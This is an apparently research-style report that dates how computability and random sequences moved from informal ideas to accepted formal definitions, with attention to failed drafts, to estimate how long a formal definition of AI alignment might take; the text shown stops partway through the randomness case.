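# How long informal computer science concepts took to become accepted formal definitions

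## What it means for a definition to be accepted, and how to date it

In computer science, a formal definition is a mathematically exact statement of what falls under a concept, meant to replace an informal idea that people already use. "Computable", "secure" and "private" were everyday words long before they had exact meanings, and researchers argued over candidate definitions before any became standard. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, but alignment has no generally accepted formal definition. Anyone who wants to estimate when it will have one can begin with how long comparable concepts took and how many candidate definitions failed first.

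In computability, for example, logicians of the early twentieth century spoke of an "effective method", meaning a procedure, set out in finitely many exact instructions, that a person could carry out with paper and pencil and without insight or ingenuity. A truth table is such a method, since a clerk who knows no logic can use one to check whether a formula is true in every case. The idea is clear enough to use but too loose for rigorous reasoning, because it doesn't specify what "without insight" rules out. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed an exact replacement, under which a function has an effective method if an idealised machine can produce its values by reading and writing symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that, if Turing was right, mathematicians can replace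 all talk of effective methods with talk of programs for such machines.

### What a formal definition does

The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, follows the step from intuition to definition in the problem of producing bits that look random. Manuel Blum, Silvio Micali and Andrew Yao worked out the answer in the early 1980s. A generator, to begin with, is any function G that stretches a random seed of n bits into a longer string of N bits. So far this is only a description of the type of object, and a function that answers every 100-bit seed with 200 zeros qualifies. Quality comes in with a test. A program D, the distinguisher, may ask for as many strings as it likes, and it receives either outputs of G on fresh random seeds or strings of truly random bits. It then outputs 1 if it judges that the strings came from G. Its advantage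 is

Adv(D) = Pr[D outputs 1 when G makes the strings] − Pr[D outputs 1 when the strings are random].

A distinguisher that outputs 1 whenever it sees 200 zeros has an advantage of 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰ against the all-zeros generator, which is about the worst a generator can do. A good generator leaves every reasonable distinguisher with an advantage near zero. The restriction to reasonable distinguishers is necessary because one that tries all 2ⁿ seeds, and checks whether any of them yields the given string, has an advantage of at least one half against any generator. With seeds of a useful length, that distinguisher would take far too long to run.

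Once such a definition exists, people can use it in proofs. The usual proof in cryptography is a reduction, which shows that anyone able to defeat a new scheme could also defeat an older one that the field already trusts. A definition also makes attacks easier to find. Rogaway broke an authenticated-encryption scheme from the US National Security Agency within a day, which he attributed to knowing the definition the scheme had to meet. Katz and Lindell add in their textbook, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, that designers who have not defined their goal are liable to stop when their patience runs out, whether or not they have reached it.

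### Why nobody can prove a definition right

None of this shows that the definition captures the informal idea it replaced. In his 1936 paper (reprinted in Epstein and Carnielli, *Turing and Post on Computability*, 1989), Turing conceded that all arguments for his definition were at bottom "appeals to intuition". He offered three kinds: an analysis of what a person does when computing, a proof that a differently worded definition picks out exactly the same things (an equivalence result), and examples of large classes of numbers that his machines can compute. In 1952 the American logician Stephen Kleene made the general point that, because the original notion is vague, one can collect evidence that a definition matches it but cannot prove that it does.

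Alonzo Church defined effective calculability by a formal condition of his own. Emil Post, who independently arrived at a definition very similar to Turing's, objected to calling Church's condition a "definition". He thought that doing so disguised a hypothesis about the powers of the human mind, and that it "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

Some logicians think Kleene's view is too pessimistic. Elliott Mendelson pointed out in 1990 that half of the match is easy to prove. A person can follow any Turing machine's table by rote, so whatever the machine computes has an effective method. This argument is sound even though "effective method" is an informal term. In 2013, Saul Kripke tried to prove the harder half, that a Turing machine can compute anything that has an effective method. He argued that a computation is a deduction from instructions, and that first-order logic,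 the standard formal language of mathematics, can express any mathematical deduction. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof for every valid deduction, and a Turing machine can find every such proof. But the claim that first-order logic can express any mathematical deduction also links an informal practice to a formal system, so Kripke's proof assumes a match of the kind that was in question. Turing's own analysis also rests on unproved premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the analysis does imply his thesis, but nobody has shown with mathematical certainty that he listed the essential features of human computation correctly, and Gödel doubted one of them, that only finitely many states of mind matter. Proofs of this sort are useful because they shrink the gap between the informal concept and the formal definition to a few premises that are easier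 to judge, but they don't close it.

A formal definition perhaps need not match the informal concept perfectly. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of an inexact concept by a more exact one "explication". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he asked that the new concept be exact, similar enough to the old one to serve its intended uses, fruitful in theory and, other things being equal, simple. Some similarity may be given up for fruitfulness, as when biologists stopped classing whales as fish, although the everyday word had covered them. The computer scientists Bergstra and Middelburg (2010), in *On the Definition of a Theoretical Concept of an Operating System*, think some such departure is unavoidable in their own field, and note that a tree in graph theory is quite different from a tree in botany. In Carnap's view, there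 is no single correct replacement, and several may be used side by side. A historian therefore cannot date the year in which a definition became right, but can use documents to date the year by which specialists treated it as settled.

### Dating acceptance

Rogaway reached a similar position from practice. He wrote that definitions are best evaluated in retrospect, mainly by how many people and papers use them and how far those people have interesting things to say. *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (Rogaway, 2012) returns to the subject and uses the example of NP-completeness, a label for the hardest problems in a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin introduced it around 1971. A 1995 literature survey found the term in more than 6,000 papers a year, more than contained "compiler" or "database".

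Other evidence can come sooner. In *Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them?* (2010), the computer scientist Richard Lipton looks for equivalence results and asks whether the theorems that follow from a definition are ones people would expect of the idea. Katz and Lindell recommend similar checks for security definitions, but consider the test of time perhaps the most important.

This reflects a disagreement about what sort of thing a definition is. Rogaway holds that communities construct definitions for their own purposes and could have constructed others. He sketches two quite different formal accounts of shared-key encryption, both workable, and now prefers the later one. Gödel held that nobody who understood the question and knew Turing's definition could choose a different concept. Each was considering a case that suited his view, since independent attempts to define computability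 turned out to be equivalent, while attempts to define encryption often do not. The difference matters for a forecast because researchers who must first agree on what they want from a definition may take longer to settle on one than researchers who are already converging on the same concept.

Four dates are enough to set one history beside another:

- The starting date is the year in which someone first stated the informal idea as a problem that needed a precise answer.
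- The first formal attempt is the year of the first exact definition that anyone proposed for the idea.
- The lasting definition is the one, or the family of equivalent ones, that the field still uses; its date is the year in which it appeared.
- The acceptance date is the year by which there is documentary evidence that specialists treated the lasting definition as standard.

It is easy to set the starting date too early. People may pursue a goal for decades before anyone notices that it needs defining, as happened with authenticated encryption, and those decades do not count. The acceptance date tends to come out late, because agreement may have existed for years before the document that records it. The best evidence is a specialist's written report that the field agrees, such as Turing's 1948 statement that it was "now agreed amongst logicians" that his machines gave the correct rendering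 of "purely mechanical". A textbook that presents a definition without argument is nearly as good. A historian who had only the 1995 survey would conclude that NP-completeness took 24 years to be accepted, which is surely too long.

Acceptance in this sense also means acceptance by specialists only. In 2012, Rogaway counted more than 17,000 scholarly articles that mentioned zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone of a statement without revealing anything else, but he thought these proofs had had little impact on cryptographic practice.

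### Counting broken drafts

The report lists the number of broken drafts alongside the dates. A broken draft is a seriously proposed formal definition that researchers abandoned or repaired because it was inconsistent, too weak, too strong or unusable.

A definition is inconsistent if it leads to a contradiction. Georg Cantor described a set as a many that can be thought of as a one. If this means that any collection of things is a set, then there is a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Bertrand Russell showed that this is contradictory, because such a set would contain itself if and only if it did not.

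A definition is too weak if it includes things that the informal idea excludes. Katz and Lindell have often asked students to define secure encryption, and the answers tend to come in the same order. Many students first say that no adversary (an imagined attacker whose powers and goal the definition specifies) can find the key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets that definition. Next they require that no adversary can recover the message, but this still allows a scheme that reveals nine-tenths of it. Then they require that no adversary can determine any single character of the message, but a scheme that meets this requirement can still reveal whether the salary in an employment contract is above $100,000.

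A definition that is too strong excludes things that belong, and in the worst case it admits almost nothing. Lipton tells of a Princeton student who wrote a thesis proving many results about functions that satisfy |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K·|x − y|^α with α greater than 1. Then a visitor asked for a non-constant example. None exists, because dividing both sides by |x − y| bounds the slope by K·|x − y|^(α − 1), which goes to zero as y approaches x, so the slope is zero everywhere. Lipton hopes the story is only a legend, but cryptographers have a real case of the same fault. They want hash functions, which compress strings of any length to, say, 160 bits, to be collision-resistant. The obvious definition is that no efficient program outputs two different strings with the same hash. But such pairs must exist, because there are more long strings than short ones, so there is also an efficient program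 that just prints one of these pairs, even if nobody knows which program it is. No fixed hash function can therefore satisfy the definition. Theorists usually repair it by defining a family of functions, from which the user picks one at random. Rogaway dislikes this repair because real hash functions such as SHA-1 were not designed as families, and he would rather keep the single function and restate the theorems.

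A definition is unusable if people cannot work with it, even if it is consistent and covers roughly the right cases. Mihir Bellare and Rogaway's 1995 definition for distributing session keys was hard to explain and apply, and it was also too weak for some applications. It counts as one broken draft despite its several faults, and a repaired version that also fails counts as another. Informal slogans do not count, nor do classroom answers that nobody seriously defended.

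A definition does not count as broken just because it has a rival. Carnap found two exact meanings in the claim that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H. It can mean that the probability of H given E exceeds some threshold, or that E raises the probability of H. The two meanings serve different purposes, and paradoxes arose when people confused them, but neither invalidated the other. Lipton's example of a deficient definition seems similar. The usual definition of sorting requires only that a program return the same records in the order of a chosen key. The program may therefore reorder records with equal keys, so sorting a list by last name and then by first name can leave Alice Smith ahead of Alice Jones. A reader replied that anyone who wants records with equal keys to keep their order should define stable sorting rather than change the definition of sorting. Both notions are in use, so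 the usual definition has not been broken.

A refinement also doesn't count if it keeps the core idea and fixes no fault. The distinguisher test for random-looking bits has an asymptotic form, in which "reasonable" means running in polynomial time and a "small" advantage is one that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the seed length. It also has a concrete form, which gives the advantage as a number and lets the user decide what counts as "reasonable" and "small". Rogaway regards surviving such variations as the mark of a good definition.

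It is harder to judge a definition that has a surprising consequence. Giuseppe Peano found that a curve, defined as a continuous path in the plane, can fill an entire square, and Lipton concludes that the definition was incorrect. Ryan Williams, commenting on Lipton's essay, suggested that curves may instead be deeper than people thought, in which case the intuition should change and the definition should stay. He knew of no reliable way to tell the two situations apart. The test used here is therefore what the field did. Mathematicians kept the definition and speak of space-filling curves, so Peano's discovery does not count as breaking it. The same test applies when a failure occurs in a new setting. Attackers have extracted keys from smart cards by measuring their power consumption, although the encryption on the cards provably met its definition. Katz and Lindell find no fault in the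 definition, which did not describe a device that leaks in this way.

In Rogaway's experience, a first attempt at a complex definition usually contains poor choices, unexpected consequences or errors, and if the definition is important, somebody eventually finds and fixes them. He thinks such errors take little away from the value of a good definition. His evidence is his own career and what colleagues told him, all of it in cryptography, where looking for flaws is part of the job. In other fields, flaws may go unnoticed for longer. Researchers in every field also discard drafts before publishing them, so any count of flawed drafts based on published work is a minimum.

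### Choosing the cases

This report compares six concepts: computability, random sequences, agreement among computers when some are faulty, secure encryption, privacy in published statistics, and fairness. All began as ordinary ideas, and enough has been written about each to date the steps towards a formal definition. Choosing concepts this way favours famous successes, because people seldom write histories of definitions that were never accepted.

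A concept that still lacks an accepted formal definition is easy to overlook, as "operating system" shows. Bergstra and Middelburg reported in 2010 that, more than fifty years after the first operating systems, almost no explanation captured what one is. They knew this only because Middelburg had searched the literature extensively. The search found plenty of theory about details such as scheduling, but none about operating systems as such, and hardly any model that could serve as a starting point for a definition. The one they singled out came from a 1999 bachelor's thesis. The case is also hard to date. They wrote that the ambition to give a formal definition was itself new, so on a strict reading the wait began in 2010. On a looser reading it began in the 1950s, which would make it one of the longest in computer science. Leaving out unfinished cases like this, for which only a minimum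 duration is known, makes the typical wait look shorter than it is. Including fairness among the six cases partly corrects for this, since researchers have proposed many exact definitions of it for decisions about people and have not settled on one.

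## Computability, from Hilbert's problems to agreement among logicians

In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert set out twenty-three unsolved problems. The tenth asked for a process that would determine, in a finite number of operations, whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Hilbert didn't define "process", and he had little reason to, because anyone who found one could show it to other mathematicians, who would check that it worked. Proving that no such process exists does require an exact definition, because the proof must rule out every possible process.

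Hilbert came closer to asking for a definition in 1917, when he told the Swiss Mathematical Society that "decidability by a finite number of operations" needed study as a concept. His student Heinrich Behmann described the goal in 1921 as "entirely mechanical calculation according to given instructions". In a 1928 textbook, Hilbert and his assistant Wilhelm Ackermann called the decision problem the "main problem of mathematical logic". The problem was to find a method for determining whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. They expected someone to find one, but others were less sure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. John von Neumann voiced doubts in 1927, and in 1929 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy said that such a system of rules was "not to be expected". Proving that no such method exists would require a definition of "method".

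### Recursion and its limits

Mathematicians already had one exact class of functions that a clerk could calculate by rote. Soare, in *The History and Concept of Computability*, traces it to Richard Dedekind and Giuseppe Peano in the 1880s. It begins with trivial functions, such as adding one, and builds new functions from old ones by substitution and by a scheme called primitive recursion:

f(0, n) = g(n)
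f(m + 1, n) = h(m, n, f(m, n))

Here g and h are functions already in the class. The scheme gives the value at 0 directly and each later value in terms of the one before. Addition repeats adding one, multiplication repeats addition, and powers repeat multiplication. The Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem showed in 1923 that much of elementary number theory can be developed using functions in this class.

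The class is nevertheless too narrow, as Ackermann proved in a paper of 1928. His function uses recursion on two variables at once. In the simplified version that textbooks now use, it is

A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n)).

A clerk with enough paper can work out any value, because each use of a rule either lowers the first number or keeps it and lowers the second, so the calculation must end. But the values grow very fast. With m = 1 the function is n + 2, with m = 2 it is 2n + 3, and with m = 3 it is 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3. With m = 4 it is a tower of powers, and A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. Each use of primitive recursion only repeats an earlier function a given number of times, which raises the rate of growth by a limited number of these levels. Since a definition uses the scheme a fixed number of times, every primitive recursive function of n stays below A(m,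 n) for some fixed m. A(n, n) is not primitive recursive, because it would then stay below A(m, n) for some fixed m and every n, and setting n = m would make A(m, m) smaller than itself.

### Church's logic and λ-definability

Alonzo Church, at Princeton, arrived at the first definition of the whole class of computable functions by accident. In papers of 1932 and 1933 he presented a new logic that he hoped would serve as a foundation for mathematics and avoid paradoxes such as Russell's. Zach's *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory* quotes a letter of July 1932 in which Church told Gödel that the only evidence for the consistency of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* was that people had used it for some time without meeting a contradiction. Church thought that an equal amount of work in his own system should provide equal evidence. His students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser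 did that work, and by the spring of 1934 they had found a contradiction. They used Gödel's technique of coding formulas as numbers to reproduce Richard's paradox, in which one lists everything definable and then defines something that differs from every item on the list. Their proof appeared in 1935. Every sentence is provable in an inconsistent system, so Church's logic could not serve as a foundation for mathematics.

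Church's notation for functions survived from his system of logic. In this notation, λx[x² + 3] stands for the function that takes x to x² + 3, and applying it to 2 means substituting 2 for x. Without the logical axioms, the notation has only variables, functions and application, so Church represented the number n as the instruction to apply a function n times. The number 2 became λfx.f(f(x)). A function on the positive integers is λ-definable if some λ-formula, applied to the formula for n, always reduces by repeated substitution to the formula for the function's value at n.

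Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, recalled that even subtracting one looked impossible in the λ-calculus until he found a method in a dentist's office early in 1932. He started with the triple (1, 1, 1) and repeatedly applied a formula that turns (a, b, c) into (b, c, c + 1). This gives (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on. After n applications, the first entry is n − 1 for every n above 1. Church told him that he had just about convinced himself that no formula for subtracting one existed. Kleene went on to define every calculable function that he and Church could think of, and around the beginning of 1934 Church proposed that the λ-definable functions were all the effectively calculable ones.

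Kleene tried to refute the proposal with a diagonal argument. If f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on is a list of all the functions that meet some definition, then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 differs from each of them. The argument works for primitive recursive functions because a clerk can write out the definitions in order and each one yields a value for every n. So g is calculable but missing from the list, which shows, without relying on growth rates, that the class is too narrow. The argument fails for λ-formulas because some of them never reduce to a number for certain inputs, and a clerk has no mechanical way of striking these from the list. Kleene saw this quickly and "became overnight a supporter of the thesis".

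Gödel, who was visiting Princeton, called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church's only evidence at that point was that Kleene kept succeeding in showing that functions were λ-definable. Gödel suggested writing down axioms for the generally accepted properties of effective calculability and working from those. Church replied that if Gödel proposed any definition that seemed even partially satisfactory, he would undertake to prove that λ-definability included it.

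### Herbrand's equations and Gödel's repair

Gödel produced a candidate within months, though not in response to Church. In a letter of April 1931, the French logician Jacques Herbrand had suggested a way to cover all recursions at once. As Gödel reported it, an unknown function φ is recursive if a set of equations connecting it with known functions, in any combination, has exactly one solution. Ackermann's function easily meets this definition.

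The trouble is that equations can have exactly one solution that nobody can calculate. Take a property R(x, t) that anyone can check, and require, for all x and t, that

φ(x, t) = 1 if R(x, t) holds,
φ(x, t) = 0 if it does not hold and φ(x, t + 1) = 0,
φ(x, t) = φ(x, t + 1) + 1 in all other cases.

If the property holds at t or somewhere later, working backwards from the first such place fixes φ(x, t). If it never holds from t onwards, φ(x, t) must be 0, because a positive value would have to fall by one at every step forever. So there is exactly one solution. But φ(x, 0) = 0 means that an endless search fails, and for some properties no mechanical method can tell for every x whether the search will fail, so Herbrand's condition, read in this way, is too weak.

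In his 1934 Princeton lectures, Gödel restricted the form of the equations and required that, for each choice of arguments, exactly one value be derivable by substituting numbers for variables and equals for equals. In the example, the value 0 cannot be derived this way, so the equations no longer define anything. Functions that meet Gödel's conditions are called general recursive. According to Zach, Gödel offered them as an account of "recursive" and not yet of "calculable", and he later wrote that he was "not at all convinced" at the time that they included every possible recursion.

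### Church's thesis and the gap in its support

Church and Kleene soon proved that the general recursive functions are exactly the λ-definable ones. In April 1935 Church announced to the American Mathematical Society that a function is effectively calculable if and only if it is general recursive. He published this claim, now called Church's thesis, and his reasons for it in 1936. He also proved that no general recursive function can compute which λ-formulas reduce to a final form. If the thesis is true, no method can determine this, and Church used this result to show that the decision problem has no solution.

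Church argued partly from the fact that two "widely different" and equally natural definitions had turned out to cover the same functions, which he took as a sign that they were as general as the informal idea allowed. He also argued directly, supposing that to calculate f(m) is to derive a statement "f(m) = n" in some system of logic. One can then compute f(m) by searching through all derivations in order until one ends in such a statement. If each rule of the system is a recursive operation, the whole search is recursive, and therefore so is f.

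The argument depends on the claim that each rule is recursive. Church was entitled to assume only that each rule is effectively calculable, since otherwise nobody could use the system. He wrote that he would "interpret this to mean" that the rules were recursive, which assumes for single steps what the thesis asserts for whole calculations. Soare calls this a fatal weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* is less critical, and notes that the logician Wilfried Sieg, who called this step a stumbling block, made no such complaint about a similar argument by Hilbert and Paul Bernays. On the remaining worry, it quotes Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, who asked what rules out "an entirely new kind of rule of proof" whose steps are not recursive. Church knew of this possibility, and when the Polish logician Józef Pepis claimed that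 some calculable functions are not recursive, he answered that finding one would mean discovering "an utterly new principle of logic". That is a good reason to expect the thesis to be true, but it does not prove that every rule must be recursive.

Gödel remained unconvinced, although one of the two definitions was his own. The logician Georg Kreisel later asked about equivalence results, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" Two definitions that agree are either both right or both wrong. Agreement is stronger evidence when the definitions have independent starting points, but these two came from a small circle in Princeton whose members attended one another's lectures.

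### Turing's analysis of a human calculator

Alan Turing was a 22-year-old at Cambridge when he heard about the decision problem in lectures by Max Newman in the spring of 1935. Newman later recalled saying that a constructive process is one that a machine could carry out. A year later Turing gave him a finished paper. The "real question at issue", wrote Turing, in *Turing on Computability*, a reprint of that paper, was which processes a person can carry out in computing a number. The word "computer" then meant a person who did calculations for a living, and he listed what such a person's work involves:

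1. The computer writes symbols on paper divided into squares, with at most one symbol in each square.
2. The computer can tell apart only a finite number of kinds of symbol. With infinitely many, some would look too much alike.
3. The computer can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, say B, and needs several looks to read anything longer.
4. In shifting attention, the computer moves at most a fixed distance, say L squares, from a square already in view.
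5. The computer can alter only symbols in view. Any larger change breaks up into steps that each alter a single symbol.
6. The symbols in view and the computer's present "state of mind" together settle what the computer does next and which state of mind follows.
7. Only finitely many states of mind make a difference to the calculation.

Turing then described a machine with a part for each item. It has a tape of squares, a finite alphabet, a scanner that reads up to B squares and moves up to L squares at a time, and a finite number of internal settings in place of states of mind. An ordinary Turing machine, which reads one square and moves at most one square at a time, can do the same work in more steps. So if the list is correct and complete, a Turing machine can compute whatever a human computer can.

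Critics have questioned several parts of Turing's analysis. Gandy thought that Turing moved too quickly from two-dimensional paper to a one-dimensional tape, since neighbouring squares on a page may be far apart on the tape. States of mind seem the weakest point, because a mind may have powers that a machine lacks. Turing showed how to replace them with written notes. After each step, the human computer could write a note explaining how to do the next step and write the next note, so that someone else could continue from the notes alone. Even if states of mind were mysterious, a finite table could describe the computer's behaviour as long as there were finitely many states and finitely many things the computer could see at any moment. This reply fails only if the number of states is infinite, and Gödel came to doubt decades later that it was finite.

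Gödel nevertheless accepted the thesis after he saw Turing's analysis. He said that logicians had not perceived the concept of a mechanical procedure sharply until Turing "brought us to the right perspective". In Turing's analysis, a person carrying out a single step looks up one of finitely many situations in a table and changes at most one symbol. A finite table is recursive, so the premise Church had assumed now follows from a description of what people do when they calculate. Earlier evidence compared formal definitions with one another or with functions people happened to think of, whereas Turing compared his definition with the activity that the informal word describes. Church conceded this advantage in a 1937 review, writing that Turing's version made the identification with the ordinary notion "evident immediately".

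Equivalence results carried some weight with Gödel. The logician Martin Davis told Kleene in 1979 that he thought these results, together with Turing's arguments, had persuaded Gödel. Gödel had observed in 1936 that moving to a stronger logic adds no new calculable functions, and ten years later he praised computability as the first notion of its kind whose definition does not depend on the choice of formal language. Turing's work also strengthened the case from equivalence, because he had started from calculation with paper and pencil, while Church had started from the foundations of logic. Turing learned of the Princeton work only when his paper was ready to send off, and he added an appendix outlining a proof that his definition and λ-definability agree.

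### Definition or hypothesis

Emil Post published nearly the same analysis as Turing's in 1936, with a worker marking boxes instead of a machine. He knew of Church's work but not of Turing's. He complained that Church had hidden a hypothesis under the word "definition", and suggested treating the identification of effective calculability with a formal notion as a "working hypothesis" and continuing to test it. Logicians more or less followed this advice. Kleene introduced the word "thesis" in 1952, in a survey of the evidence to date. Every effectively calculable function that anyone had investigated was Turing-computable, and every known way of making new calculable functions from old ones had a counterpart for machines. László Kalmár argued against the thesis in 1959 but persuaded few. Further definitions, from Andrei Markov's algorithms to register machines, which resemble a simple modern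 processor, define the same class of functions.

Other logicians took up Gödel's early suggestion and looked for axioms. In 1980 Gandy stated four for mechanical devices, including ones that change any number of symbols at once, and proved that a Turing machine can simulate every device that satisfies them. In 2008 Sieg turned Turing's account of the human computer into four axioms. That year Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich described a computation as a sequence of states that changes by fixed rules and starts with only basic arithmetic, and proved that every numerical function computed this way is recursive. They called the result Church's thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that their theorem doesn't mention effective calculability. A proof from axioms that did mention it would have the same weakness as Kripke's, since it wouldn't prove that its axioms describe calculability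 correctly.

Rescorla (2016), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts Church's thesis, and with it the standard class of computable functions, but denies that Turing's work explains what "computable" means. Turing machines manipulate symbols, so a machine computes a function of numbers only once we specify which symbols stand for which numbers. A contrived notation could attach to each numeral a mark that gives the answer to an unsolvable problem, and a trivial machine could then "compute" the answer by reading the mark. To exclude such notations, we have to require that the link between symbols and numbers be computable, which uses the very notion the analysis is meant to explain.

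### Dates and drafts

In 1948 Turing stated that logicians now agreed on the definition of computability. He had an interest in its acceptance, but logicians who had hoped for or assumed a solution to the decision problem had already changed their position. Hilbert and Ackermann removed their hopeful sentence about the problem from the 1938 edition of their book. In 1939 Hilbert and Bernays, who had assumed five years earlier that the problem was solvable, published their own proof that it was not. Agreement may therefore have come up to a decade before 1948, the date of the first explicit report of it. By then, the definition had also been used to define other concepts, such as randomness.

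The starting date is harder to fix. In 1900 Hilbert wanted a process, and no one had yet noticed that the idea of a process needed defining, so a strict reader would reject that year. His lecture of 1917 fits the wording better. The year 1928 is when the question that forced a definition took its final form. Since the 1917 lecture lies between them, 1900 and 1928 serve as outer limits:

| | Years from 1900 | Years from 1928 |
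|---|---|---|
| First formal attempt: Herbrand's letter, 1931 | 31 | 3 |
| Lasting definition: Church and Turing, 1936 | 36 | 8 |
| Acceptance: Turing's report, 1948 | 48 | 20 |

Post would have an earlier claim to the first attempt if unpublished work counted. In the early 1920s he devised a system that, by his own later account, corresponded to Turing's universal machine, a single machine that can simulate all the others. He described it in an article he wrote around 1941, which wasn't published until 1965.

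There was one broken draft, Herbrand's condition. It was a serious attempt to capture all recursive functions, but Gödel had to repair it because it did not guarantee that anyone could calculate them. Primitive recursion was too narrow, but no one is recorded as proposing it as a definition of everything calculable, and Gödel knew its limits when he used it. Church's logic was inconsistent, but he meant it as a foundation for mathematics. A more generous count of three would include both, but not λ-definability, because the definition Gödel rejected in 1934 was correct.

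## Random sequences, from von Mises to Martin-Löf

If a coin comes up heads a hundred times in a row, almost anyone will suspect the coin. Yet a fair coin produces that result with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the same as any other particular sequence of a hundred tosses. D'Alembert, Condorcet and Laplace argued over such puzzles in the eighteenth century, according to *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009). In 1919 the Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises took up the puzzle and called for a definition of a random sequence. He thought probability theory should study random sequences as geometry studies lines and planes, and he made them infinite, as geometers do, to keep the theory simple.

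Von Mises called a random sequence a collective and gave two axioms. For coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, they are:

1. The proportion of 1s among the first N terms approaches a limit p as N grows.
2. Every infinite subsequence picked out by a selection rule has the same limit p. A selection rule decides whether to include a term using only the terms before it.

The alternating sequence 101010… satisfies the first axiom with p = 1/2 but violates the second, because taking every other term from the start gives only 1s. The second axiom rules out successful gambling systems. For example, a player who bets only on tosses that follow four tails should do no better than one who bets on every toss. Von Mises took this as a fact of experience, since so many people had tried systems at the casino and lost.

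### What counts as a selection rule

The axioms don't define what counts as a rule. If any mathematical function counts, the only collectives are trivial ones with p equal to 0 or 1. For any sequence, there is a list of the places where its 1s occur. The rule "select the places on this list" depends only on the place number, so it makes no use of the term it selects, yet it selects only 1s. The list exists even though no gambler could know it in advance. Several authors had pointed out this problem by the early 1930s.

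One way out was to allow very few rules. In 1928 the American mathematician Arthur Copeland proposed a definition that in effect allows only rules like "select every term that comes straight after 011". The philosophers Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper later made equivalent proposals. Sequences that meet this definition exist, and a program can generate one by writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another. This was a problem for von Mises, who could not call a sequence random if someone could predict it.

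Popper presented his version to a mathematical seminar in Vienna in February 1935, and Abraham Wald, a member of the seminar, responded at once with a better one. Wald observed that any system of logic can express only countably many rules, because it contains only countably many formulas. Each rule fails on a set of sequences with probability zero, and countably many such sets together still have probability zero. Collectives therefore exist for any countable set of rules, and Wald thought nobody could conceivably need more. Von Mises adopted this version as a vindication of his axioms.

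The question of which system of logic to use remained open until 1940, when Alonzo Church, who had defined computable functions four years earlier, made the choice unnecessary. In *On the Concept of a Random Sequence*, he argued that a roulette player cannot use a system without a means of calculating what it prescribes, so the admissible rules are the computable ones. It follows that no program can generate a random sequence with p strictly between 0 and 1, because the rule "select the places where the program prints 1" would then be computable. Church acknowledged that one can prove random sequences exist but cannot construct one, and he conceded that elementary questions about tossing a coin would then depend on "powerful (and dubious)" methods.

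### Ville's one-sided sequence

By then the French mathematician Jean Ville, who had attended the same Vienna seminar, had found a different fault. He announced in 1936, and proved in a thesis published in 1939, that for any countable set of selection rules, some sequence passes the test for every rule but still behaves in a way that a fair coin almost never would.

Wald's own method of building collectives shows how. Suppose there are n rules. Before writing each term, work out which of the rules would select it, and sort the places into 2ⁿ groups accordingly. Then fill each group with 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Each rule selects some of these groups entire and none of the others, so the terms it selects are half 1s in the limit. With the single rule "select every term that follows a 1", the method gives

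1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 …

and the rule selects 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on from it, as it should. For an infinite stock of rules, one adds them one at a time at very long intervals.

But every group starts with a 1 and alternates, so the 0s never outnumber the 1s, whether counted from the start of a group or from the start of the sequence. The proportion of 1s approaches 1/2 only from above. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem of probability theory, implies that with probability one the proportion for a fair coin keeps crossing from one side of 1/2 to the other.

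A gambler who knew that the 1s never fall behind the 0s could get rich, but not under von Mises's rules, which in effect fix the size of each bet. In *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, Bienvenu and Shen (2018) consider a sequence of this kind in which the lead of one symbol grows slowly but without limit. A gambler who bets one dollar on that symbol every time wins an unlimited sum without ever going into debt, but the winnings per toss shrink to zero, so no selection test detects them. In 11001100…, the lead keeps returning to zero. Each time it does, the next symbol must be a 1, so the gambler can stake everything on it.

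Ville therefore proposed to let the stakes vary. He described a strategy by the capital m(x) that the gambler holds after the results x, with m(x) never negative and

m(x) = (m(x0) + m(x1)) / 2,

which means that the bets are fair. He called such a function a martingale. For any set of sequences with total probability zero, he showed, some martingale grows without bound on every sequence in the set. Selection rules cannot do this.

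Few people saw why Ville's theorem mattered. Von Mises accepted it but saw no reason to change his axioms, and admitted that he did not understand Ville's alternative. Wald protested that critics who had said the theory excluded too many sequences now said it excluded too few. Von Mises and Wald's position was not unreasonable. In *A New Start*, a chapter of his 1987 thesis on random sequences, the Dutch logician Michiel van Lambalgen defends von Mises by arguing that someone who takes probability to be only limiting frequency has no reason to demand the law of the iterated logarithm as well. But the mathematicians who later returned to the problem did demand it, so the field treated Ville's example as a refutation of the definition.

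### The idle years

Hardly anyone worked on the problem between 1939 and 1963. In 1933 the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had given axioms for probability that start from the probabilities of sets of outcomes and do not use random sequences. At a conference in Geneva in 1937 most leading probabilists preferred his approach, and by the 1950s almost everyone used it. Probabilists could prove that the set of sequences violating a given law of probability had probability zero, and they saw no need to call such sequences nonrandom.

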